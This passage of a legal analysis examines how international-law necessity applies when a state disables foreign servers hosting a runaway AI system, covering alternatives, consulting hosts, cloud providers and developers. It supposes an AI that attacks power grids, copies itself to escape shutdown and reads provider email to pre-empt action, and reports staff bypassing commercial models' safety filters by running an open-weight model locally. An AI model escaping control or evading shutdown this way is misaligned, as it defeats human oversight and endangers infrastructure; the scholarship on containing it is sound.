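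The committee left the question open because its role was limited. An annulment committee can set an award aside for certain serious faults, but it does not hear appeals or decide the case again. This committee needed to find only that the tribunal had to answer the question, at least implicitly, and had not done so. Wilson (2012), in *The Enron v. Argentina Annulment Decision*, praised the committee for giving later tribunals an adequate model for analysing the condition. However, the model consists of questions. When Egypt argued for a "balanced" interpretation of necessity in a later case, the company suing it replied that the *Enron* committee had chosen not to decide the point.

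Manton notes that the problem does not seem to have come up in practice, but proposes that tribunals ask only whether a lawful alternative passes a minimum threshold. An alternative that passes defeats the plea, even if the unlawful measure would have worked better, and the tribunal should ignore any that does not. Manton argues against comparing probabilities because the economists in the Argentine cases did not express their evidence in that form and lawyers could hardly do better.

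A threshold is better than comparing measures by the share of harm each would prevent multiplied by its chance of success. If the state could always take the measure with the higher product, it could choose an unlawful measure at 0.81 over a lawful one at 0.79, and the word "only" would mean very little. A tribunal applying a threshold still needs numbers, because it has to decide both how much protection is enough and how likely that protection must be. A single product doesn't separate these questions. A measure certain to prevent 30% of the harm scores 0.30, and so does one with a 30% chance of preventing all of it. If a power grid collapses unless 80% of its substations keep running, the first measure is useless, while the second has a 30% chance of preventing the collapse.

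The committee's example comes out differently depending on the rule, even if the state meets every other condition:

| How the tribunal treats effectiveness | Result for the state that took the unlawful measure |
|---|---|
| Any lawful measure counts, however weak | The plea fails |
| The tribunal compares expected protection | The plea succeeds, by 0.81 to 0.30 |
| An alternative must be able to prevent 80% of the harm | The plea succeeds, because the lawful measure prevents 60% at best |
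| An alternative must be able to prevent 50% of the harm | The result depends on whether a one-in-two chance is good enough |

### Weak measures against an AI system

A practical threshold is to count a lawful measure as an alternative only if the danger remaining after it would no longer be a grave and imminent peril. The state would then have no need to disable anything abroad.

Whether a partial remedy counts as an alternative depends on the kind of harm. If the AI system is stealing from bank accounts and the banks can block 60% of the transfers, they save 60% of the money, and the remaining losses may no longer be grave. But if a single command can shut down the grid, a filter with a 60% chance of blocking each attempt has only about an 8% chance of blocking five in a row. Such a filter barely reduces the danger, so it should not defeat the plea of necessity, even though a partial remedy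 counted against Hungary in the Danube case.

Several weak measures can together form a real alternative. If three lawful steps each have an independent 50% chance of stopping the attack, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The acting state cannot dismiss each step separately and ignore the combination. Edwards's alternative for Argentina, for example, combined a devaluation with help for debtors.

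The calculation holds only if the three steps succeed or fail independently. If they all depend on the same night-shift engineer believing a warning, the chance of success may still be close to 50%. The steps may also interfere with each other. For example, the first could cause the system to move its copies before the other two take effect.

A state can also rely too loosely on the idea of a package to defend its own conduct. In *LG&E*, the tribunal accepted that "an economic recovery package" was Argentina's only way out, although there might have been several ways to draft it. Manton calls this clearly wrong, because almost any comprehensive plan would meet that test. The claim that "a coordinated cyber response was necessary" would be just as vague. The state has to justify the specific operation against the specific combination of lawful steps it could have taken.

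### A small chance of catastrophe

The comparison changes again if failure would be catastrophic. Suppose a lawful measure is 98% likely to stop the AI system, while disabling the servers is 99.9% likely to do so. If the system would otherwise cause a blackout costing €1 billion, the expected loss is €20 million with the lawful measure and €1 million with the unlawful one. Most people would say the lawful measure is good enough. If the system would instead cause €1 trillion in damage, the expected losses are €20 billion and €1 billion, and a measure with a one-in-fifty chance of failure no longer seems to safeguard the state's interest.

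A fixed reliability threshold would treat both cases alike. A threshold that rises with the severity of the harm would be more sensible, but no court is known to have applied one. It would also be open to abuse, because no lawful measure is perfectly reliable. A government could reject every alternative by describing a large enough disaster, and the "only way" condition would no longer restrain it.

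The requirement of a grave and imminent peril gives some protection against this. A small chance that the lawful measure will fail is different from a small chance that the system is dangerous. In the Danube case, the Court said that a peril must be more than a possibility. Manton thinks the Court went too far in demanding near-certainty about long-term dangers, and would give some weight to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective action against serious environmental damage. The state would still need scientific evidence that the danger is likely, and a lack of evidence of safety would not be enough.

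A government that merely fears a 1% chance of disaster from an AI system is therefore unlikely to reach the question of alternatives. If it has strong evidence that the system is about to attack, it can reasonably argue that a 2% chance of an alternative failing is too high.

### The test from trade law

Trade law has a more developed test. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a government restrict trade where this is "necessary" for purposes such as protecting health or public morals. *New Approaches to the State of Necessity in Customary International Law* (Alvarez-Jiménez, 2010) reports that the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body asks whether a less restrictive alternative was "reasonably available". The alternative must provide the level of protection the government has chosen. It must also be practicable, without undue administrative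 difficulty or prohibitive cost, though higher costs alone do not rule it out.

The World Trade Organization's test is much easier for governments to meet than Article 25. France had banned asbestos to end the health risk completely, and the WTO's Appellate Body held that controlled use was not an alternative because building workers would still have faced some risk. In a case about American restrictions on online gambling from abroad, it held that talks with the complaining state were not an alternative either, because their outcome was uncertain. The International Court of Justice had taken almost the opposite view in Hungary's case, where it counted continuing negotiations against Hungary's plea of necessity.

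Under the trade test, the lawful measure in the *Enron* example would not count as an alternative, because it gives less protection than the unlawful one. An acting state that decided to accept no risk to its power grid could also use this test to dismiss almost any filter or request for help.

Alvarez-Jiménez would nevertheless bring this approach into Article 25. Trade tribunals can be lenient about alternatives because the opening words of the GATT exception separately forbid arbitrary discrimination and disguised trade barriers, and several measures have failed on that ground. Article 27 could provide a similar safeguard for necessity, since a tribunal can define the emergency narrowly and order compensation. But Article 27 matters only after the plea has succeeded. It could reduce what a state gains from an unnecessary shutdown, but the shutdown would still be excused, and a rich government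 might be willing to pay the compensation.

An investment tribunal borrowed the trade test in *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* (2008). As Manton describes the case, the tribunal was interpreting Article XI, the emergency clause that the *LG&E* tribunal had relied on. It asked whether Argentina could reasonably have taken another measure that complied with the treaty or was less inconsistent with it, and excused all but one set of measures. The tribunal said it could use the test because Article XI descended from older American treaties whose wording reflected the GATT. Manton objects that it cited no evidence for this and overlooked many differences between Article XI and the GATT clause. Other scholars have defended the decision, including the tribunal's president, Giorgio Sacerdoti.

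Whoever is right about Article XI, *Continental Casualty* does not help a state that has disabled foreign servers and has no similar treaty clause to rely on. The tribunal distinguished the treaty clause from customary necessity. It reasoned that stricter conditions are appropriate for the customary plea because a state can invoke it against almost any obligation, whereas Argentina and the United States had agreed on their own exception. The host state could therefore cite the decision against the acting state.

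In *Private Litigation in a Public Law Sphere*, Burke-White and von Staden (2009) reject the trade test for investment disputes for a different reason. They think arbitrators often lack the expertise to judge public policy and should give governments some discretion. That argument is weaker for servers because the alternatives are more definite than in economic policy. A tribunal could still require alternatives to be practicable, as trade lawyers do, without letting the acting state choose its own level of protection.

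### Alternatives the state was already using

A state's own conduct can show which alternatives were really available. Unión Fenosa Gas, a Spanish company, depended on Egyptian gas for a liquefaction plant at Damietta, and the supply almost stopped. Egypt pleaded necessity, citing the unrest that followed its 2011 revolution and the danger of blackouts. The company replied that Egypt could have set gas aside for it, bought gas abroad or at least shared gas proportionally among all users.

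The tribunal rejected Egypt's necessity plea in ICSID's *Award* (2018), after comparing how Egypt had treated different gas users in 2012–13. Deliveries to industry had fallen by 12% and those to power stations and a rival gas plant by 14%, but deliveries to the Damietta plant had fallen by 60%, which left the company without 96% of the gas it was due for export. The tribunal reasoned that if cutting off Damietta had been the only way, Egypt would have had to cut other commercial users to a similarly minimal level, which it had not done. Damietta received 0.3 billion cubic metres that year and industry 14.8 billion, so Egypt could have doubled the plant's supply by taking about 2% from industry.

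Egypt lost the case and had to pay more than $2 billion, according to IISD's *Egypt found liable for the shut-down of an electricity plant*. Lee, in *The 2011 Egyptian Revolution and the Defence of Necessity*, reads the award as another example of the strict approach, while Paddeu and Waibel welcomed it as more careful than earlier decisions. Both descriptions are fair, because the ICSID tribunal gave Egypt no leeway but relied on a specific alternative instead of assuming one existed. It did not calculate whether sharing the shortage evenly would have prevented the blackouts. It may not have needed to, because the disruptions had begun in 2006 and continued after the revolution, and the tribunal blamed them on Egypt's long-standing energy policies.

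A tribunal could make the same comparison between servers. Suppose copies of the AI system are running with two providers at home and two abroad. The acting state telephones the domestic providers, who close the accounts within an hour, but disables the foreign servers without calling anyone. The host state will ask why it didn't call the foreign providers too. The acting state may have a convincing answer, for example that the foreign copies were directing the attack and had only minutes left to run, or that the foreign providers had already refused. But it can hardly claim that asking a provider was never a real option when it asked the domestic providers that same day.

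## Asking the host government first

Article 25 does not oblige the acting state to warn or consult the host state before disabling servers on its territory, although the drafters put such a duty in Article 52, on countermeasures. Under Article 52, a state must first call on the wrongdoer to meet its obligations, announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It may skip the last two steps if it has to act urgently to preserve its rights. A host state therefore cannot defeat a plea of necessity merely by showing that nobody contacted it.

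Failing to ask the host government first can defeat a plea of necessity under the "only way" condition. If the host's police could have disconnected the machines in time, or its government would have agreed to the operation, the acting state had a lawful alternative. The acting state must prove that it had no such alternative, and it will struggle to prove how a government would have answered a request it never received. In most cases, then, it has to ask, and it can safely skip the request only if it has evidence that asking would have achieved nothing or made the danger worse.

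### Asking for help and asking for permission

The acting state can ask the host to stop the AI system or to consent to the remote operation. It should ask for both, because a host that cannot stop the system may still be able to consent.

According to Arimatsu and Schmitt, a threatened state cannot plead necessity for acting alone when the host is both willing and able to stop the hostile operation, even if the threatened state has more advanced technology. If the host's police would do the job well enough and in time, a government cannot plead necessity because it is sure that its own excellent cyber unit would do it faster and more neatly.

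Suppose the host has three cybercrime officers and none of them is on call. It cannot stop the system, but its foreign minister can still agree to the operation in a two-minute call. If the minister agrees, there is no breach and the acting state needs no defence. The acting state may therefore have to ask for consent even when it knows that the host cannot stop the system itself.

The host government's consent is easy to overlook as a separate alternative, because lawyers often borrow the phrase "unwilling or unable" from the law of self-defence. Some states claim a right to use force against armed groups in a country that is unwilling or unable to deal with them. In *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, Terranova lists factors that commentators have used to judge whether a country is able, including its response to earlier incidents, its reputation for obeying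 international law and a lack of resources. Terranova worries that the poorest countries will nearly always count as unable to deal with weaponised AI, which would let others intrude on them at will, and would drop the word "unable" from the doctrine. The plea of necessity protects such a country somewhat better, as long as tribunals treat its consent as a separate alternative.

A third government may also offer to help. Arimatsu and Schmitt give the example of a state that could decrypt the malware locking up another state's systems. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* records a disagreement among its experts about whether the threatened state must accept such an offer. Most thought it must, because any feasible lawful alternative rules out necessity. A minority thought a state need only consider its own capabilities. The majority has the better argument, since the Commission's commentary expressly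 counts cooperation with other states as a "way" of protecting an interest.

### What the United Nations norms add

Lahmann goes further than the text of Article 25 and argues that a state should normally have to notify the country where the malicious activity originates before taking intrusive measures, unless there are "strong indications" that asking for help would be futile or even counterproductive. Lahmann says a United Nations group of governmental experts has acknowledged a general obligation of this kind, though not specifically for necessity.

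The group's 2021 report explains norms that an earlier group drew up in 2015. Under norm 13(c), states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace. In the passage that Lahmann quotes, the group adds that a state harmed by such activity should notify the state where the activity originates. That state should confirm receipt and do what it reasonably can to help find out whether anyone has broken international law. Confirming receipt of the notice does not mean agreeing with its contents.

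Under norm 13(h), a state should respond to appropriate requests for help from another state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to mitigate malicious activity against that infrastructure from its own territory. This fits a runaway AI system better than norm 13(c), which concerns internationally wrongful acts. A system that nobody controls can attack a power grid, but it may not be acting for a state or an international organisation, and only they can commit such acts.

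Both norms are voluntary, so a state that ignores them breaks no law, and a tribunal could not reject a plea of necessity just because the acting state disregarded norm 13(c). The tribunal could still use the norms as evidence. UN member states have endorsed them by consensus, so an acting state would have to explain why it skipped a step it had itself called responsible behaviour. Norm 13(h) also makes it harder to claim that a request was bound to fail, because the host had said it would respond to one.

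### Is a request a "means"?

A lawyer for the acting state might answer that a request protects nothing, because a government can make one, wait six hours and still lose its power grid. The best support for this argument is the dispute over American restrictions on online gambling. According to a summary on the website of Our World Is Not for Sale, a network of trade campaigners, a first panel had ruled against the United States for turning down Antigua and Barbuda's invitation to talks. The panel thought the talks might have identified another measure that complied with trade law.

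The WTO Appellate Body reversed that finding in *United States* (2005). It reasoned that consultations are "by definition a process, the results of which are uncertain", so a tribunal could not compare them with the restrictions or treat them as an alternative (para. 317).

That reasoning makes sense for open-ended talks. If the host replies to an urgent request by proposing that experts meet next week to discuss the evidence, the meeting would not stop an attack tonight. But when a state asks the host to disconnect four named machines, the alternative is the disconnection, which a tribunal can compare with the remote operation in speed, reliability and side effects. By making the request, the acting state finds out whether that alternative is available.

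The Commission's commentary also suggests that an option can count as an alternative even when its outcome is uncertain. The Commission counts action through a regional fisheries agency as an alternative, although nobody can be sure what the agency will decide until it meets. If uncertainty ruled out an alternative, cooperation with other states would hardly ever count, because they are always free to refuse.

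Once the state has asked the host government for help, it has to wait only as long as a useful answer could still arrive. If the host gives evasive answers, the state can treat the host's help as unavailable.

### The two French agents on Hao

The fullest judicial account of one government asking another for consent in an emergency is the *Rainbow Warrior* award, in the United Nations' *Case concerning the difference between New Zealand and France* (1990). In July 1985, French agents sank the ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour and killed a man on board. A New Zealand court sentenced two of the agents, Major Alain Mafart and Captain Dominique Prieur, to ten years in prison. The two governments later agreed that the pair would instead spend three years at a French military base on the Polynesian atoll of Hao, and could not leave "for any reason" unless both governments consented.

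In December 1987 Mafart had severe abdominal pains, and a French army doctor advised an emergency return to a hospital in France. The French ambassador took the request and the doctor's opinion to an official in Wellington between 10 and 11 on a Saturday morning. The only aircraft immediately available was due to leave Hao on Sunday.

New Zealand answered in about four hours. It wanted its own military doctor to examine Mafart first, and offered to fly the doctor straight to Hao. France took about sixteen hours to reply that foreign aircraft could not land at the base. New Zealand then suggested sending the doctor through Tahiti. The French government thought this would take days, and flew Mafart to Paris without New Zealand's consent. It let a New Zealand doctor examine him there on the day he arrived.

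France won on this removal. The tribunal set three conditions for excusing it. There had to be extreme urgency, which the other state either recognised promptly afterwards or which was clearly demonstrated. France had to restore the original situation once the emergency was over. It also had to make a good-faith effort to obtain New Zealand's consent. The tribunal did not blame either side for the failure to examine Mafart on Hao, because it had happened over a weekend between capitals half a day apart, and through several ministries. (France still broke the agreement later by not sending him back once he had recovered.)

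The second case began similarly on 3 May 1988, when France told New Zealand that Prieur was pregnant and needed care that Hao could not provide. New Zealand replied the next day that it would not unreasonably withhold consent if the medical situation justified her departure. It found an obstetrician to examine her, and France agreed. An airline strike then delayed the doctor until 6 May.

At 11 a.m. Paris time on 5 May, France gave a new reason, saying that Prieur had to see her father, who was dying of cancer. New Zealand replied at 9.30 that evening that it would not consent on this ground, but that its offer about the pregnancy still stood. An hour later France announced that Prieur was leaving immediately, and her special flight took off at 11.30.

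The tribunal thought it very unlikely that France had organised the flight in the hour after its announcement, or even in the two hours after New Zealand's refusal. It concluded that France had decided that morning to remove Prieur with or without approval. France had demanded consent rather than asked for it, to gain 24 or 36 hours. It had broken the agreement by failing to seek consent in good faith.

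So a state can ask, fail to get consent, act anyway and still have a defence. But it cannot ask for the sake of appearances while the operation is already under way. A tribunal would compare the time of the request with the time of the order to the cyber unit. Preparing the operation while waiting for an answer should not count against the acting state, since it may need to act the moment the answer arrives. But if the state gave the order to proceed before the host's deadline passed, and nothing had changed in the meantime, the request looks like the one in Prieur's case.

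These findings do not apply straightforwardly to necessity. The tribunal was dealing with distress, and it called the Commission's draft article on necessity "controversial". The good-faith effort also had a basis in the 1986 agreement, which expressly required consent. But sovereignty also requires consent, and it would be odd if a state had to make a serious effort to get it before moving a sick officer but not before disabling a data centre.

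### Silence before an attack, and consultation at sea

In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the International Court of Justice treated the lack of a complaint as evidence of whether an attack was necessary. American forces had attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, and the United States argued that Iran used the platforms to support attacks on shipping. The Court noted (para. 76) that the United States had complained repeatedly to Iran about mines and attacks on neutral ships, but found no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms. The Court thought this did not suggest that the United States saw attacking them as necessary.

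The case was about self-defence under a treaty, where the test of necessity is somewhat different. O'Meara describes that test as whether force was the only reasonable choice of means, and mentions law enforcement in cooperation with the state of origin as one possible alternative. The same inference would still hurt the acting state in a case about servers. If that state had written to the host for months about tax fraud and spam but had never mentioned the AI system, a judge would want to know why, though the reason might be that the state had only discovered the system that morning.

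The best model for a rule on asking first is the 1969 Intervention Convention, which governments agreed on after the *Torrey Canyon* disaster. It lets a coastal state take measures on the high seas against a ship that threatens its coast with serious oil pollution. Article III requires the coastal state to consult the other affected states, particularly the ship's flag state, before acting. It must also notify the people and companies whose interests the measures are likely to affect, and take their views into account. In cases of extreme urgency, it may act without consultation or break off consultations already begun. It must then promptly report what it has done.

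The convention deals with the same kind of danger as Article 25, where the state affected by the measures is blameless, and it makes consultation the normal course. It does not apply to servers, but a tribunal could sensibly adopt its standard for remote disabling. A host state has an even stronger reason than a flag state to expect consultation, because disabling a server could violate the host's territory, while measures on the high seas take place in no state's territory.

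The duty to report afterwards is also worth copying. The Commission's commentary on distress, in the United Nations volume on state responsibility, notes that an emergency does not release a ship's captain from every other rule. A captain who shelters from a storm in a closed port must still report the ship's arrival. Similarly, a state that had no time to call the host before the operation will seldom have a good reason not to call once the servers are down. The host may need to restore a hospital's records or look for other copies of the system.

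### Whom to ask, and how

An urgent request needs to reach both someone who can decide and someone who understands the technical details, and these are rarely the same person. An engineer in the host's national incident response team may find the server in minutes but have no authority to order a shutdown, let alone consent to a foreign operation. The duty officer at the foreign ministry may be able to reach a minister but not understand the technical details. The acting state should contact both at once and tell each about the other.

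There are three main kinds of channel:

- The United Nations opened a global directory of contact points for cyber incidents in May 2024. Governments can list a diplomatic and a technical contact, and the organisers test the entries with periodic messages. Participation is voluntary.
- Police forces have networks that operate day and night, including the one under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Their job is to help with investigations, for example by preserving data, so an officer who answers at once may still have no power to switch anything off.
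- Incident response teams work with one another directly and through their international association, FIRST. They are usually the best people to verify the technical evidence.

None of these replaces an ambassador or a call between ministers. In the Mafart case, neither government had a special emergency channel, but France's ambassador in Wellington got a considered reply from the prime minister within four hours on a Saturday.

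Formal legal assistance is far slower. A committee of the parties to the Budapest Convention found in 2014 that requests for electronic evidence normally took between 6 and 24 months. A review group appointed by the American president estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. Russia took several weeks to refuse Estonia's request for legal assistance after the cyberattacks of 2007. A state that sent only a formal request in an emergency would not have made a serious attempt, because it would have known that the answer would come too late. For the same reason, the host could not point to this procedure as an alternative that was available to the state.

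These figures mostly measure the time needed to gather evidence for a trial. Disconnecting a machine takes less work, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a host could do it if its officials treated the request as an emergency. The acting state should find out beforehand by holding exercises with the countries that host most of the world's rented computing power. A test call that went unanswered for two days would also be much stronger evidence that asking is futile than a general belief that the host is slow.

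In *Rainbow Warrior*, New Zealand argued that a state seeking consent in good faith must give full information in time, must not obstruct attempts to check it, and must leave a reasonable opportunity to decide. By that standard, a state that wants to disable foreign servers should identify the machines by address and, if it can, by customer account. It should explain what harm it expects and why, and include evidence the host can check itself, such as a traffic pattern visible in the provider's logs. It should say exactly what it wants the host to do, ask for consent to act itself if the host cannot, and give a deadline with the reason for it.

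Governments will be reluctant to share secret intelligence, but they can often give the host enough information to examine the right machine without revealing how they learned about the system. A host that asks to verify the claim has not refused to help. The *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal thought New Zealand's decision to send a doctor clearly implied that it would consent if the doctor confirmed the danger. An acting state that treats every question as obstruction could abandon an alternative that was about to work.

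### The 2016 operation and the PlugX clean-up

In 2016, American officials argued over whether to ask host governments first. United States Cyber Command was preparing an operation, called Glowing Symphony, against the Islamic State's propaganda network. Its operators planned to use the group's passwords to lock its media staff out of their accounts and delete their material, some of which was on commercial servers in allied countries.

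Ellen Nakashima reported in *The Washington Post* in 2017 that US officials had argued fiercely about whether to tell the host countries first. The CIA, the State Department and the FBI feared that allies would cooperate less on intelligence and policing if they found out later. According to Nakashima's sources, the United States eventually notified about 15 countries and took action in five or six. One was Germany. The scholar Max Smeets wrote in 2019 that the German government had received some form of notice but nobody had asked for its consent in advance, which caused much frustration.

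Telling an ally about an operation without asking for its consent is the weakest way to involve it. The acting state gives up some secrecy, but the operation does not become lawful, and the state cannot say that the host refused. The United States has not publicly defended its operation as one of necessity, so the episode cannot show what Article 25 requires. It does suggest that a government can tell a dozen others about a sensitive operation without ruining it, although most of the details are still secret.

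The PlugX clean-up was based on the opposite assumption. PlugX is malware that spreads on USB sticks and receives commands from a control server. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia acquired an abandoned IP address that one version of it was still contacting. Over six months, about 2.5 million IP addresses in more than 170 countries connected to it, 90,000 to 100,000 of them on a typical day. PlugX has a built-in command to delete itself, so Sekoia could have tried to clean all the infected machines from its own server.

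Sekoia held back because sending commands to other people's computers was legally difficult. In April 2024 it proposed that each country decide for itself whether to clean up infected computers, and in July French prosecutors and gendarmes began the clean-up with Europol's support. Sekoia later reported that 34 countries had asked for data about their infections, 22 had shown interest in the clean-up and ten had gone ahead. The operators sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 addresses. In the United States, the FBI obtained court warrants and removed PlugX from 4,258 computers.

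The French operation shows that governments may think it right to ask even when the operation is harmless and plainly helps the owners of the machines. It also shows that a state may get little by asking. Only about 6% of the affected countries took part, and the first deletions came roughly three months after the proposal. Officials had no reason to hurry because nobody faced an imminent disaster, and some would surely have moved faster if their own power grid had been at risk. But a state that needs to stop forty servers in a dozen countries should expect several governments not to have an answer ready, and some may not even know which of their agencies has the power to give one.

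### When the host refuses, cannot act or does not answer

The host's answer affects both the plea of necessity and the possibility of countermeasures.

| What the host does | Plea of necessity | Countermeasures against the host |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the system in time | Fails, because there was another way | Not available |
| Consents to the operation | Not needed within the limits of the consent | Not needed |
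| Could act, but refuses to act or consent | Possible | Possible, if the refusal breaches a duty |
| Cannot act and refuses consent | Possible | Normally not available |
| Does not answer by the deadline | Possible, if the request was a serious one | Only if it knew of the harm and could have stopped it |

A host government that does not reply has not consented, but its silence does show that help did not arrive in time. How much weight the silence carries depends on how the state made its request. A message sent to a general inbox at three in the morning, with an hour to reply, is very weak evidence that help was unavailable if the host has a duty officer whose number is in the United Nations directory. The evidence is strong if the state called that officer, the embassy and the incident response team, and waited as long as the danger allowed without an answer from any of them.

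The host might refuse to wipe the servers but offer to cut their outside connections. If this would stop the harm, the acting state has an alternative to its own operation, even if it would have preferred to destroy the system. It can accept the host's plan and keep its own operation ready in case the plan fails.

If the host could act but refuses, it may breach the duty to stop serious harm from its territory. The acting state could then justify remote disabling as a countermeasure. The "only way" condition does not apply to countermeasures, so the acting state would not have to rule out every alternative at home and abroad.

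The request helps to establish the breach, because the host can then no longer deny that it knew. But a refusal is not always a breach. A host that lacks the means to stop the system has not violated the duty, and according to Arimatsu and Schmitt it does not have to accept help from the victim or anyone else. A weak government can therefore lawfully refuse to let the acting state intervene, which leaves that state with necessity as its justification.

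Timing may also be a problem. Arimatsu and Schmitt note that states cannot take countermeasures in anticipation of a wrong, and that the host's duty begins only when the harmful operation is under way or, perhaps, imminent. If the AI system is still preparing its attack, the host may not have breached its duty by refusing. Necessity can cover action before the harm begins, so it may be the only one of the two defences available when the acting state most needs one.

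Countermeasures also may not involve force, as an arbitral tribunal confirmed in a 2007 dispute between Guyana and Suriname, so permanently destroying the machines would be risky. They must also be commensurate with the injury. In the Danube case, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river after Hungary abandoned the dams, and the Court held this disproportionate even though Hungary had broken the treaty first. A careful government would word its original request so that it also counts as the demand Article 52 requires, by stating which duty the host would breach by doing nothing.

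### Leaks and several host states

A request can make matters worse if news of it reaches the AI system or somebody who wants to protect it. The system might be reading the provider's email, or an official might warn the customer who rented the servers. If the system could then copy itself elsewhere within minutes, the acting state would lose its chance to disable it. Lahmann's exception for counterproductive requests covers this, but it requires strong indications that asking would backfire. A general fear of leaks is not enough, because nearly any secret can leak and states would then never have to ask.

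How large the risk has to be depends on what the request might achieve. Suppose the remote operation has a 95% chance of success, and the host has a 60% chance of stopping the system in time if asked. Assume that a leak would ruin both, and that the acting state can still carry out its own operation if the host does nothing:

- If it does not ask, its chance of success is 95%.
- If it asks and the risk of a leak is 5%, its chance is 0.95 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95), or about 93%.
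- If it asks and the risk of a leak is 50%, its chance is 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95), or 49%.

A loss of 46 percentage points is a good reason to bypass a host government that would probably have solved the problem, but a loss of two points is a poor one. The acting state will not know these figures precisely, but it should be able to say which situation it thought it was in, and why.

The state can also reduce the risk by speaking to one trusted official, in person or over a secure line, and keeping the request off any network that the system might have entered. If it needs only consent, it can describe the danger and the type of operation first, and give the server addresses shortly before it acts. This still gives the host a choice, though it may refuse to agree on that basis.

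Secrecy is harder to keep when several states host the servers. If the acting state asks ten governments and each request has an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Asking them one after another is worse, because the system has longer to react and may move when the first servers go down. It is usually better to approach all the hosts at about the same time and agree on a single moment for the shutdown. At that moment, hosts that can act would disconnect their own servers, while the acting state would disable servers in states that have consented and, if it still has no other way, in states that have not.

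The acting state may decide to leave out one government because it has good evidence that officials there are protecting the system. That evidence does not justify leaving out the other nine, unless telling them would probably alert the tenth. One host's refusal also does not prove that its neighbour would have refused. Each government whose servers are disabled can bring its own claim, and the acting state will have to explain to each one why it did not ask first or could not wait for an answer.

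## Alerting the cloud provider and the AI developer

A host government that agreed to stop the AI system would probably start by calling the cloud provider, whose engineers can find the machine and switch it off. The acting state can make that call itself. If the system depends on a model that the developer still runs, the state can call the developer too. Either company might end the danger in minutes without any state breaching the host's sovereignty.

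It is less clear whether the acting state must alert the provider and the developer before it can plead necessity. Article 25 asks whether the act was the only way "for the State" to protect its interest. The International Law Commission's commentary mentions help from other states and international organisations, but not from companies.

### Is a company's help a "way for the State"?

The acting state can argue that it only has to use means it controls. A foreign company has no obligation to help it and may refuse, ask for a court order or wait until its lawyers are available. Governments have at least accepted norms about helping each other in cyberspace, and they have legal powers over the companies on their territory. The Commission also did not include companies in its examples in 2001.

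But the Commission wrote that "way" is "not limited to unilateral action" and "may also" include cooperation, which reads more like an example than a complete list. The Commission counted help from other governments even though they, like companies, are free to refuse. Having no authority over a company is therefore a poor reason for the acting state to ignore what the company could do.

Older cases support the same conclusion. In *Russian Indemnity*, the tribunal thought that the Ottoman Empire could have borrowed the money it owed, even though a lender might have refused. A Dutch salvage company spent days trying to refloat the *Torrey Canyon*, and Britain bombed the ship only after it had broken up. Britain's statement that all other means had failed would not have been credible if it had bombed the ship while the salvage was succeeding.

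Lahmann argues that a state must use any non-intrusive means that would stop the incident without infringing the host state's rights, and gives technical examples such as disconnecting part of a network, patching software and installing backups. The rule exists to protect the host state, and that reason applies equally when a foreign engineer does the disconnecting.

The better view is that a company's help counts as another way to avert the danger if the acting state could probably have obtained it in time by asking. The company's freedom to refuse affects whether its help was available, and if it actually refused, the help was not available. If voluntary help did not count, a state could break into a foreign data centre and plead necessity even though the owner would gladly have switched off the machine.

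The acting state should ask the provider to have its own staff disconnect the server, because then no foreign state acts on the host state's territory. If the provider instead gives its passwords to the acting state's cyber unit and the unit disconnects the server, a foreign state has acted there, and the provider cannot waive the host government's rights. The acting state should therefore use the passwords only if the host government consents.

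### From an internet address to a switched-off machine

The acting state will often start with nothing more than an internet address that is sending hostile traffic. Public registries show which organisation holds each block of addresses and whom to contact about abuse. Providers keep reassigning addresses to different customers, so the notice must also give the exact time of the traffic. With that information, a provider can take five steps:

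1. It matches the address and time to a machine and a customer account.
2. It isolates the machine by blocking its network traffic but leaves it running. The system can then no longer send commands or copy itself elsewhere.
3. It copies the disk and the working memory. The memory disappears when the machine loses power, and it may hold the only record of where other copies are running.
4. It revokes the account's passwords, access keys and open sessions, so that the system cannot simply start another machine.
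5. It suspends the account, switches off the machine, and searches for other accounts with the same payment details or the same software.

A provider in a hurry may suspend the account first. Suspension could destroy the memory, or it could only stop the customer from logging in while the programs keep running. If only minutes are left, the provider should cut the connection first and take the other steps later.

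If the system has already planted a timed command in the power grid's computers, neither isolation nor disabling the server from abroad will help. The acting state therefore cannot cite that limit of isolation as a reason to prefer its own operation.

A cooperative provider will often be more effective than a military cyber unit. It does not have to break in, it can pick out one customer's machine among thousands, and it can restore the machine if the warning turns out to be wrong. The acting state will therefore find it hard to argue that the provider's help would have been less effective, unless the provider was too slow or the system could escape the provider's control.

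### What the developer can still switch off

An AI agent consists of a model, which decides what to do, and ordinary software that carries out the decisions. The two can run on different machines, perhaps in different countries. The developer's power to stop the agent depends on where the model runs.

If the rented server holds only the software, it has to send each request to the model on the developer's machines. The developer can look for the account making the requests and revoke its access. The foreign server stays on, but the agent can no longer decide what to do. Disabling that server is therefore not the only way to stop the system, and it may be a worse way, because software on another server could use the same account.

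If the system holds several customers' access keys, revoking one achieves little. The developer could block requests that follow the same pattern, or withdraw the model from everyone for a few hours. Withdrawing it would be expensive and would annoy many customers, but expense and inconvenience do not rule out an alternative.

The developer loses this control once somebody has copied the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without contacting the developer. The same is true of an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

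Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, saw this difference when it investigated a break-in in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first sent records of the attack to commercial models for analysis, but the developers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines, where those filters did not apply. A developer would likewise be unable to block a runaway system that ran on copied weights.

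The acting state should still call the developer in that situation. The developer may be the only one that can say whether the weights have left its systems. It also knows how many chips the model needs, which would help providers look for customers who have recently rented that many. But the developer can then only help find the copies, and someone else has to switch them off.

### Ordering a company to act abroad

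If the developer is based in the acting state, a court or regulator there may be able to order it to stop running the model. Users in other countries would also lose the service, but international law gives them no general right to keep it. Such an order raises few sovereignty problems if the developer's machines are in the acting state.

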